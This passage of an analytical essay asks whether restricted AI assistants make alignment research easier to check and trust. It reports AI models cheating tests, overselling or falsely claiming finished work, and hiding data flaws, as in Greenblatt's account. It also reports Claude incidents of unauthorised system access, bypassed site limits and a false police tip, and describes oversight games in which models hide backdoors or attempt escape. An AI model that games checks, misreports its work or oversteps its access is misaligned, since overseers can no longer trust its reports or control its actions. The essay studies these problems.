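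Checking mathematics without a formal proof takes much more work. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on 700 problems. All of them were listed as open in a public database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose.

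The team did not have enough experts to read 700 solutions, so an AI verifier inside Aletheia first discarded all but 212. Mathematicians, most of them from other specialties, then cut these quickly to 27, and a smaller group of specialists examined what remained. Twelve of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade. The other 200 came out as follows:

| Result of human grading | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
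| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 13 good answers, eight were already in the literature. The other five seemed new, but some were only partial solutions, and the team's experts thought none of the five would make a research paper on its own.

The longest and hardest part of the work was finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it answered the question Erdős meant to ask. Checking the mathematics was easier. This does not fit well with Ma's expectation that experts can quickly form a first opinion on novelty, while checking validity takes more work. A likely reason is that human authors normally do much of the checking for novelty before they submit anything. They know their field and rarely write up an answer that is trivial or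 decades old. When an AI system works through hundreds of obscure problems, nobody has done that filtering, so the reviewers have to do it.

The project also gives some indirect evidence on narrowness, because specialising in mathematics did not make Aletheia's output easy to check. Aletheia was a mathematics research agent, though built on a general model, and experts in the field agree about what counts as correct. Yet more than two thirds of the solutions that passed its own verifier and that people could grade were fundamentally flawed.

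Later projects have reduced different parts of the work of checking. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) selected 68 open problems in advance for their interest and difficulty, allowed each AI system $300 per problem, and required a formal proof of every solution. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Experts still had to judge which problems mattered, but only once per problem rather than once per attempted solution.

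*Bolzano* (2026) describes an AI system that made 3,800 automated attempts at open problems taken from recent papers and found a few hundred solutions. The researchers sent these to the papers' authors, so people outside the project had to do some of the checking. AI graders can do part of this work. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes one that its developers considered a reasonable substitute for experts on competition-level proofs. But the grader had a reference solution, which open problems lack, and the developers still used human experts for all their main results.

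### What a certificate leaves undone

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in a post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in the proof checker Lean uses a type of number that includes zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

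An expert would spot that mistake in seconds, but some statements are far longer than the one for the Riemann hypothesis. Buzzard describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the part that defines the most exotic groups.

The formal statement may also differ from the claim in the accompanying paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw Lean code with a paper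 could easily have assumed that it did.

When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, a successful check may not support the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that faithful translation is in general extremely hard to guarantee. For example, they found a mismatch between the written and formal versions of OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because Alpöge released it only as Lean code, without a written version.

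A certificate also does not give anyone an understanding of the proof. Tao (2026) announced three AI-assisted results on the same day in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and ordered them by how "digested" they were, with the Riemann proof last. Rubinstein has since written a 265-page draft guide to that proof with the help of AI models. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others in classical language but does not yet prove any of them outright. In *Human skepticism and formal verification*, Friedman (2026) writes that he believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this belief essentially an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument himself.

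A number theorist who only needs the hypothesis to be true can use it now. Alignment researchers would often also need to understand why a result holds. If a training method makes today's model more honest, they have to know why before they can judge whether it will work on the next one. They would also have to decide whether a theorem about an idealised AI system applies to a real one, which a proof checker cannot determine.

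### Training a model to be easy to check

Developers can also train a capable model to write clearer explanations. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They first found that training a model only to get the right answers to grade-school mathematics problems could make its written solutions harder to follow. They then trained it in a game against a much smaller model, the verifier, which was trained to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model earned reward for solutions that the verifier accepted, provided they were correct when it played a "helpful" role or wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. Over many rounds the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became clearer.

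Human judges with limited time also became more accurate at assessing the helpful solutions as training went on, but less accurate with the sneaky ones. However, the legible model solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers.

Like restriction, this gives up some raw output to make checking easier, but the model keeps all its subjects and skills. The experiment also suggests that a producer can be much more capable than its checker and still write things the checker can assess. It used simple problems with known answers, though, so it is weak evidence about research where experts disagree on what a good answer looks like.

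### Oversight when the producer is more capable

The best case for limiting ability itself comes from work on scalable oversight, which studies how weaker overseers, often with AI help, can supervise stronger systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the overseer's chances change with the capability of both sides. They set language models against each other in four games:

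- In **Mafia**, five villagers talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In **Debate**, a judge reads two models arguing for opposite answers to a question and picks one.
- In **Backdoor Code**, one model hides a flaw in a working program and another has to notice it.
- In **Wargames**, an AI system in a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it.

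Engels and colleagues gave each model separate Elo ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight. Elo ratings come from chess. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give even odds, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time. The researchers then fitted lines relating each model's rating in a game to its general ability. For general ability, they used the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

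From these lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the final system were 400 points ahead of the first trusted overseer in general ability. The estimate allows for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. With the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. Even the Debate figure is poor, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The rates fall further as the gap in ability grows.

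These numbers seem to support keeping assistants close to their overseers in ability. *The Oversight Game* (2025) similarly describes a 2024 study of weak models judging strong ones as finding that oversight works in some conditions but breaks down when the gap in ability becomes too large.

The fitted lines give less support for limiting the assistant. In Debate and Wargames, models with more general ability were hardly better at defeating oversight, while more able overseers did clearly better. Using a weaker overseen model would therefore have helped the overseer very little. In Backdoor Code, more able models won more often, but mainly because their altered programs worked as intended. Among the backdoors that worked, those from more capable models were no harder to detect. Mafia was the only game in which the overseen side got better at deception itself, and the villagers improved even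 faster.

The games are also very different from checking research. The researchers told the models to deceive, whereas much of the checking cost in premise 1 comes from honest mistakes. The hidden flaws were often obvious to people, and the escapes were only simulated. The experiments tested only single steps of oversight, so the success rates for nested oversight are calculated from the fitted lines. But if the fitted pattern holds for research, better checkers would reduce checking costs more than weaker assistants would, and a group could use those checkers on an unrestricted assistant too.

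## Do restricted assistants make fewer low-quality errors?

Hard-to-check work is less of a problem if it is rarely wrong. Restriction could therefore be worthwhile even where it doesn't make checking easier, if premise 2 is true and restricted assistants make fewer low-quality errors.

Low-quality output is work that looks finished but is careless, incomplete or wrong. People in this debate usually call it slop, the common insult for mass-produced AI text and pictures. A report on an experiment that never ran counts as slop, but a plain "I could not solve this" does not, because nobody would mistake it for a solution.

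### Slop as a danger in its own right

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks slop is a bigger danger than scheming. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he describes the path to disaster he considers most typical. An AI company builds a system of roughly human ability and asks it how to align superintelligence. The system's proposal looks fine at first glance, but nobody can test it properly without building a superintelligence. The company's alignment team has only worked on weaker systems and misses the flaw, so the company goes ahead and learns of the mistake too late, if at all.

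The AI in this story need not have a hidden aim. In one variant, it flatters the team with clever arguments that their favourite ideas will work. In another, a researcher asks it to attack its own proposal, and it returns arguments that sound good but have a subtle and fatal hole. Wentworth argues that this happens because an argument that satisfies a few particular researchers is easier to find than a solution. Someone could examine the system and correctly conclude that it is not scheming, and its answers could still be wrong.

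Wentworth was criticising AI control, the study of safeguards that work even if an AI system tries to get around them. Buck Shlegeris, one of its main proponents, replied that stopping an early AI from escaping or sabotaging research is valuable on almost any view. The two did not resolve their disagreement about how likely such scheming is.

Most restrictions would not prevent the disaster Wentworth describes. The AI in his story only has to give a wrong answer that people believe, which an assistant that can only answer questions can also do. It doesn't need to take any action or know anything about weapons.

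Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, finds the story plausible. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), he reports that when he asked language models for new proofs, he often got proofs that looked right but assumed the conclusion in one step. He thinks the models strongly favour convincing answers over correct ones when the two conflict. His position depends partly on the claim that an early powerful AI would do much less harm by answering "I don't know".

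A commenter on Demski's post objected that an AI that produces slop is an AI that does not work very well. Its ideas for building better AI would also be slop, so it could hardly speed progress towards superintelligence. Demski answered that people can quickly test whether such ideas work in the short term and discard the failures. Slop persists where feedback is slow, as in long-term safety. This disagreement matters for premise 2. If slop is only a sign of weakness, more capable assistants will produce less of it, and any restriction that reduces ability will lead to more. But if systems can become more convincing faster than they become more correct, a less capable assistant might do less harm.

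### Frequency, detectability and correlation

An assistant can make fewer errors than another and still do more damage with them, because three quantities matter:

- **Frequency** is the share of outputs that contain an error, which is q in Lijo's model.
- **Detectability** is how long a reviewer needs to find an error (k in the model), together with the share of errors that no review would find.
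- **Correlation** is how far errors in different outputs go together. Lijo's model has no term for it, since it treats every draft on its own.

In Demski's experience, errors in AI-written proofs became less frequent but harder to detect. The proofs he got from early models were obvious slop. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a little while, and the holes in proofs from OpenAI's o1 took him even longer to find. He agrees that the models were getting better overall.

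Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a weak model gets half its proofs wrong, but a reviewer needs only 5 minutes on average to find the mistake. A strong model gets a fifth wrong, but each mistake takes an average of 60 minutes to find. As in the earlier worked example, a caught error takes up 60 minutes and a missed one 6,060. A reviewer who follows Lijo's formula spends about 32 minutes checking each of the weak model's proofs and three hours on each of the strong model's. The reviewer lets through one bad proof for every 1,200 checked from the weak model and one for every 100 from the strong one. Checking, repairs and missed errors together take up an average of 67 minutes per proof for the weak model and 252 for the strong one.

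So the weak model makes errors more often, but its errors are easier to detect and it is cheaper to use. This comparison is too favorable to the weak model, because many wrong proofs can't be repaired in an hour and a strong model can attempt theorems that a weak one cannot. It also may not apply to restricted assistants that aren't weak.

To see why correlation matters, suppose two assistants each write 100 analyses and get 10 wrong. One makes ten unrelated mistakes, while the other makes the same mistake ten times because it measures deception with a faulty script. The second assistant's wrong results agree with each other, which looks like confirmation, so people are more likely to build on them. However, a reviewer who finds the faulty script can correct all ten analyses at once.

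### Overselling, stopping early and cheating

In April 2026 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt described at length the low-quality work he was getting from AI agents. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published his account as *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which were then Anthropic's leading public models, often on long and difficult jobs.

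On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone but reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the trickier parts, where success was harder to see. When Greenblatt asked it to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often left out substantial pieces without saying so. Another time, agents built a set of questions that should have taken several steps of reasoning, but each question gave away one of the intermediate answers. When asked to show some of the data, the AI presented a tidy sample without comment, but it named the flaw at once when asked whether there were any issues.

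Greenblatt also saw a lot of cheating. He once had several agents work separately on raising a score, then asked another to merge their methods. The merging agent did not point out that one method was blatant cheating, and he lost time tuning the combined version. Cheating was most common on very hard tasks that no program could grade cleanly. On some types of task it happened well over half the time, though he is not sure how far this applies elsewhere. Opus 4.6 left fewer jobs badly incomplete than Opus 4.5 but cheated more, perhaps because he had started giving it tasks that made cheating more likely.

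He guesses that training rewarded the models for appearing to succeed on tasks that graders could not check well, and that this behavior carried over into real use. He doesn't think the models were carrying out a hidden plan. He almost never saw a warning in a model's output that the work might be bad.

These observations rest mainly on the experience of one researcher, Greenblatt, with some impressions from colleagues. He did not count errors systematically, and he says his way of using AI probably makes the problems more common and more visible. He expects them to be much rarer when people work closely with an AI on ordinary programming. Newer models have also replaced the ones he used. He gave about a 70 percent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks equally demanding for the models of that time. But he thought something similar would very likely persist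 on tasks where experts disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported overstated write-ups from newer models.

People who replied to the post disagreed about how bad this is. A researcher at an AI company wrote that the post had raised their estimate of how common overselling is, but still called current systems fairly well aligned. On this view, the models have picked up bad habits, which are easier to detect and measure than a deliberate strategy would be. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, suggested that honest incompetence might be more serious. People notice overselling because it shows up even in fairly easy tasks, but an AI that tries hard and still can't solve the difficult parts of alignment may produce solutions that look good to people and to itself.

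Dai's worry applies equally to restricted assistants, but some of the behaviors Greenblatt saw require the freedom to act. An assistant that only answers questions can't rig a test or abandon a long job halfway. The forecasting model that picks the better of two methods can be wrong, but it can't oversell its work. Removing dangerous skills, however, has no obvious effect on any of these behaviors.

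Barring models from taking actions would not fix another of Greenblatt's complaints, that they barely seemed to try on conceptual and writing tasks, because such tasks need no tools. Giving a general model a narrow job is not enough either. The head of a software-security company replied to the post that models scanning code for flaws seem to report something even when they find nothing real. They list harmless features, such as the lack of a login on a service that was never supposed to have one.

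Restriction could even increase low-quality errors if it lowers ability, because Greenblatt found these errors most common near the limit of what a model could do. A task that is comfortable for the best general agent might be at the limit for a restricted assistant. His account also suggests that many of these errors are frequent but easy to find. When he asked Opus 4.5 whether it had followed all the instructions, its immediate answer was typically that it had not.

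### Why reviewers may miss the errors

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about undetected errors in what they call the overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming. This estimate depends on fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much they can infer from an honesty test about behaviour that nobody can safely observe.

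Human scientists make such errors too. In the nineteenth century most physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance thought to carry light waves. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Physicists corrected the error because they kept testing their ideas. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, since an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

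Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from the developers' own reports as signs that current systems already produce bad work. Both figures are for programming tasks that are impossible to complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed the task in 29 percent of samples. No system can honestly succeed at an impossible task, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch today. An assistant that could not edit files or run code would have no tests to cheat, though it might still answer an impossible question confidently.

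They give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot than errors in human research. The first is optimisation pressure. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to human judges, who mark down the errors they notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss. The same happens to a restricted assistant if its developers train it on human approval. Mule and colleagues instead trained their forecasting model to predict leaderboard results, which did not reward it for being persuasive. This method works only where the outcome is already known, and developers can use it to train general agents too. They can also counter this pressure by training a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check, as OpenAI did.

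Agents may also make mistakes no person would make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model under test. Models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information might also leak in ways a human reviewer would never think to check. A non-agentic assistant could still suggest the bad file name. Narrow training may help more than removing agency, because people who see the same type of answer hundreds of times can learn how it usually goes wrong.

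Solutions for superintelligence may need arguments that people cannot follow. Limiting an assistant's ability might keep it from producing such arguments, so reviewers would be given fewer that they cannot check. But if a solution depends on one of these arguments, the restricted assistant would avoid the error only by failing to solve the problem.

Agents can write far more research than people can, which means more errors in total and more hurried reviewers. A restricted assistant might produce less per hour, but a company could run more copies of it. If volume is the problem, the company could just as well limit how much work it gives an unrestricted assistant.

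Bowkis and colleagues expect the damage to grow once agents start inventing the measures of success that other agents optimize for. A hidden flaw in such a measure would spread to all the research that relied on it. An assistant that works only with measures chosen by people avoids this, though those measures can be flawed too.

### When sound results lead to a false conclusion

The remaining reason is that errors can be correlated across papers, which can ruin an assessment even if each paper includes a careful estimate of its own uncertainty. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 5 percent chance that the theory is false and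 the papers are worthless. The chance that they all fail together is then at least 5 percent, and an eleventh paper based on the same theory would not lower that minimum.

The numbers are invented, but the example is based on one from Bowkis and colleagues. They add that the links between papers may be hard to see and can change suddenly. If the next agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper based on the assumption that it can't will fail at the same time.

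They trace correlated uncertainty to three sources: agents share weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), training data and training methods; human reviewers share biases; and human and AI researchers share assumptions and methods. Restriction can affect only the agents, and it may not change them much. Copies of a restricted assistant have the same weights, just as copies of an unrestricted one do. If a developer retrains one general model into five narrow assistants, all five will probably inherit some of its blind spots.

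Narrow assistants trained separately on different data might make less correlated errors. That would be a benefit, but it would come from the variety of the assistants. A company could seek the same benefit by using general agents from several developers, although these agents learn from much of the same public text.

A smaller body of evidence is easier to combine. An agent could pick out the few papers that matter most, but then people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers instead study whether agents can replace a large collection of papers with a few new ones that carry the same information. Reviewers could check these more easily, but producing them is a demanding research task that a narrow assistant may not be able to do. If developers leave the final assessment to people because their assistants are too restricted to attempt it, they avoid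 the agents' mistakes at that stage, but people are not reliably good at judging correlated evidence either.

### Knowing when not to answer

An assistant can avoid some low-quality output by abstaining, or declining to answer. To do this well, it has to be calibrated, so that when it is 80 percent confident, it is right about 80 percent of the time.

Small models might more easily recognize when they can't answer a question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. A model with no knowledge of Māori can say so, while a model with a little has to estimate its confidence. OpenAI adds that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. By the same reasoning, a model whose developers have filtered out all of virology could easily decline a question about viruses, while a model with a few fragments of the subject would have more difficulty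 judging whether to answer.

OpenAI blames much of the problem on how developers score their models. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that declines to answer. OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 percent of the questions, and the older o4-mini declined 1 percent. They got almost the same number right, but the older model gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Since both models are small, the difference presumably comes from training.

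Other tests penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked models 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics and told them that abstaining was better than being wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. The rate was 26 percent for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, and 81 percent for GPT-5 on its high setting.

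This seems to be good evidence for small models, but a reviewer needs to know how often a model is wrong when it does answer. One can calculate this from the published rates, ignoring partly correct answers.

| Test and model | Right, share of questions | Wrong, share of questions | Wrong, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 54% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 76% |
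| AA-Omniscience 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% |
| AA-Omniscience 2025, GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 56% |

An answer from Haiku was about as likely to be wrong as one from GPT-5, so Lijo's q was nearly the same for both. Haiku made fewer errors mainly because it gave fewer answers, and it also gave fewer correct ones.

By October 2026 the most capable models did best on both counts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a harder version of the test, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent and Command A+ at 14 percent. Carbon had the best overall score. Its published figures imply that it got about 59 percent of the questions right and 5 percent wrong, so about 7 percent of the answers it gave were wrong. A restricted assistant would now have to beat these figures to be more factually reliable.

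Model size is a poor guide in other tests as well. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters can be trained to be about as well calibrated as leading models, despite having far less knowledge. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests whether models detect nonexistent concepts. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models generally did better up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model did much worse.

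Whether larger models make fewer errors also depends on the type of error. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a test that asks models for code that cannot exist. When theory ruled out the task, the rate of made-up answers fell from 84 percent for the smallest models to 32 percent for the largest. When the request involved a software package with a plausible but invented name, size hardly helped. For two common types of package, even the largest models wrote the code 85 percent of the time. This error is usually easy to detect because the package will not install, unless an attacker has published harmful code under the invented name.

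There is less evidence on narrow training, and it is mixed. PhantomBench includes MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with extra medical training. MedGemma hallucinated 47 percent of the time on medical terms that do not exist, compared with 90 percent for the general model of the same size. But specialised versions of another model, Mistral, hallucinated more than the original. Specialising a model can evidently make it either less or more likely to answer confidently about things it has not learned.

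Abstaining more often can go with fewer errors, but it also leaves the researcher more work to do by hand. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B abstained more often than Gemma-2-9B, a model of similar size with equally broad knowledge, and hallucinated on 30 percent of questions, against 59 percent for Gemma. But several models in the same test, including GPT-5-Mini and the larger Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half of the questions. In the earlier worked example, doing a refused task by hand would take 480 minutes, while a missed error took up 6,060, so an assistant that abstains often can still be worth having if it abstains on the right questions.

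All these tests use short questions with known answers or plainly impossible requests. A model that responds "I don't know" when it can't supply a date may still report an unfinished experiment as a success, and none of the tests measures that.

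## What it costs to rely on an assistant

A reviewer can check whether a report is sound, but relying on the assistant that wrote it means using work that nobody has checked, or letting the assistant run for hours on a company's computers while nobody watches each step. Some of the harm an assistant can do never appears in the finished work. For example, an analysis may be correct even though the agent that wrote it changed files without permission.

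Premise 3 is about the trust cost, which is the cost of this reliance. It includes audits, in which people closely examine a sample of the assistant's work or test how it behaves. It also includes monitoring, which means watching the assistant as it runs, usually with another AI system that alerts a person, and containment, which means running the assistant in a sealed environment with few permissions. An incident adds delay, since research may have to stop while people investigate, and the assistant may lose access to tools it needs.

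The worked example left all of this out. The unrestricted assistant's net value there was 58 minutes higher per output, so the restricted assistant would be the better choice if trusting the unrestricted one took over 58 minutes more work per output. But much of this work is fixed, however many outputs there are. Suppose a group spends an extra 10,000 hours a year on monitoring and containing unrestricted agents. If they produce 5,000 outputs, that adds 120 minutes to each, and the restricted assistant is better. With 50,000 outputs it adds only 12 minutes, and the unrestricted assistant keeps most of its advantage. A company that already uses agents for ordinary programming also needs much of the monitoring anyway, so it would save less time by giving its alignment team restricted assistants.

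### Incidents at Anthropic in 2026

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case, the company set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), this happened in July, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam.

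*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude bypassed site limits, although the company judged that the cases it had found did very little harm. Anthropic said access would stay off until it was confident that it could monitor and control its agents. Until then, its researchers can't run any internal evaluation that needs the live web, including those meant to measure safety.

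Haiku is one of Anthropic's small models, and filling in a web form is not a dangerous skill. A weaker agent, or one trained on nothing about weapons or hacking, could have sent the same tip. Of the three kinds of restriction, only a limit on acting would reliably have prevented it. Anthropic's remedy was also a limit on acting, which complicates the comparison in premise 3. An unrestricted assistant may not stay unrestricted after an incident, so an estimate of its output that assumes constant access to every tool will be too high.

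Earlier incidents had disrupted the company's work more. In July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running without their usual safeguards so that evaluators could measure their skills, and an outside partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own evaluations. The company also stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and error, for several weeks. At the end of August, some of those parts were still waiting for a person to review them.

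Anthropic also built a monitor for its agents. If an action looks like an attempt to leave the test environment, the monitor blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI, which had incidents of its own, introduced monitoring meant to alert its staff within 30 minutes, as Fortune (2026) reported in September. If they can't resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses the model.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an audit that first searched about 141,000 evaluation transcripts. That search missed some transcripts containing a fourth incident, so Anthropic widened it to roughly 481 million. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them, finding the same four incidents and no others as severe. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed more than 150,000 hours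 to do Claude's review. Anthropic could audit this many transcripts only by relying on one of its own models to read them, and somebody then has to decide how far to trust that model.

Developers would still need to do other work on this scale if they restricted their assistants. Starting in April, before the July incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and took some researchers off model training to help. One reason was the growing number of autonomous agents inside the company. Another was that its newest model had become worth stealing, which would also be true of a very capable assistant that only answered questions. Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults such as rewarding a model for cheating. A developer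 who trains a restricted assistant by reinforcement learning needs the same quality control.

### Trusting an assistant too much

A group can also over-trust an assistant, which means believing that it errs less often than it does and so checking too little. Lijo derives the resulting loss from the model of checking used in the worked example, where q is the error rate, k the average time needed to find an error, R the time needed to repair one and c the time lost if one is missed. Suppose the reviewer believes that the error rate is m times lower than it is.

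1. The reviewer checks for k ln(q/(m × q∗)) minutes. This is k ln m minutes less than the best checking time.
2. The share of outputs with an escaped error rises from q∗ to m × q∗. Each extra escape costs c − R minutes more than catching the error would have. Since q∗ = k/(c − R), the extra escapes cost k(m − 1) minutes per output.
3. The net loss is therefore k(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per output.

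The formula holds as long as the reviewer still checks a little, which requires q to be more than m times q∗. If the reviewer underestimates the error rate tenfold, the formula gives a loss of about 6.7 × k. In the worked example, both assistants have a true error rate of 20 percent.

| Per output, with tenfold over-trust | Unrestricted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time saved | 138 minutes | 23 minutes |
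| Share with an escaped error | 10% | 1.7% |
| Net loss | 402 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Net value with correct beliefs | 228 minutes | 170 minutes |
| Net value with over-trust | −174 minutes | 103 minutes |

At this level of over-trust, using the unrestricted assistant is worse than working by hand, while the restricted one is still useful. The two assistants have equal net value if reviewers underestimate both error rates by a factor of about 3.4. This supports easily checked work more strongly than the original example did, because few groups know their assistant's true error rate on research to within a factor of three.

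However, easy checking helps only if the reviewer checks. If the reviewer accepts everything, each output from either assistant causes an average loss of 1,212 minutes (20 percent of 6,060). The unrestricted assistant replaces more work, so its net value is −732 minutes, compared with −972 for the restricted assistant. Reviewers might also over-trust the two assistants unequally, because a label such as "restricted" or "safe" might make them less careful. If they judge the unrestricted assistant correctly and over-trust only the restricted one tenfold, the net values are 228 minutes for the unrestricted assistant and 103 for the restricted one.

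Lijo tested how over-trust affects an AI reviewer that checks figures in company briefs. When he told the reviewer that the drafting model made a tenth as many mistakes as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true error rate. The reviewer was a single AI model following stated costs, so the result doesn't show how people would behave.

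Trusting an assistant too little wastes less time than trusting it too much. By the same formula, a group that believes an assistant is ten times worse than it is loses 1.4 × k, or 84 minutes with the unrestricted assistant and 14 with the restricted one. A group that is unsure of an assistant's error rate should therefore check more than its best guess requires.

### How many clean audits justify not checking

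Before using an assistant's work unchecked, a group has to establish that the error rate is below the threshold q∗. If the true error rate were q∗, the chance of finding no errors in n audited outputs would be (1 − q∗)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent at about n = 3/q∗, so the group needs about that many audits, all without errors, to rule out a rate of q∗ or higher with 95 percent confidence.

In the worked example, q∗ is 1 percent for the unrestricted assistant and 0.17 percent for the restricted one, so the group would need about 300 clean audits of the first and 1,800 of the second. The restricted assistant needs more audits because its work is easier to check. A reviewer who could catch most errors in half an hour gains little by skipping the check, so the assistant has to be very reliable before skipping makes sense.

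Each audit of the restricted assistant is also quicker. An audit that catches 95 percent of errors takes about 3k minutes, which is three hours for an unrestricted output and half an hour for a restricted one. Ignoring the few errors that such audits miss, 300 audits of three hours take 900 hours, and so do 1,800 audits of half an hour. The totals match because the number of audits is 3(c − R)/k and each takes 3k minutes, so k cancels out and the total is 9(c − R) minutes. In this model, easier checking doesn't reduce the total time needed to show that checking is unnecessary.

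Neither assistant in the example could pass, because each gets 20 percent of its outputs wrong and so has about a 1 percent chance of even 20 clean audits in a row. A more accurate assistant might pass, but only for the kind of task audited, and a cautious group would restart the audits when the developer changed the model. A narrow assistant would therefore need only one set of audits, while a general agent would need one for each kind of work the group wanted to leave unchecked.

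These calculations also assume that the assistant does the same quality of work whether or not anyone will audit it. That assumption holds reasonably well for honest mistakes but not for scheming, and even 1,800 clean audits might reveal very little about a scheming assistant's unaudited work. The best argument for non-agentic assistants is that people could rely on audits again if the assistant had no objective to hide.

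### Tool AI and agent AI

The idea of a powerful system that only gives answers is older than today's language models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an institute that studied the dangers of superintelligent AI. He contrasted agents with tools such as Google Maps, which works out a good route, displays it, and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. He thought much more capable systems could work the same way, and that the institute had neglected this possibility.

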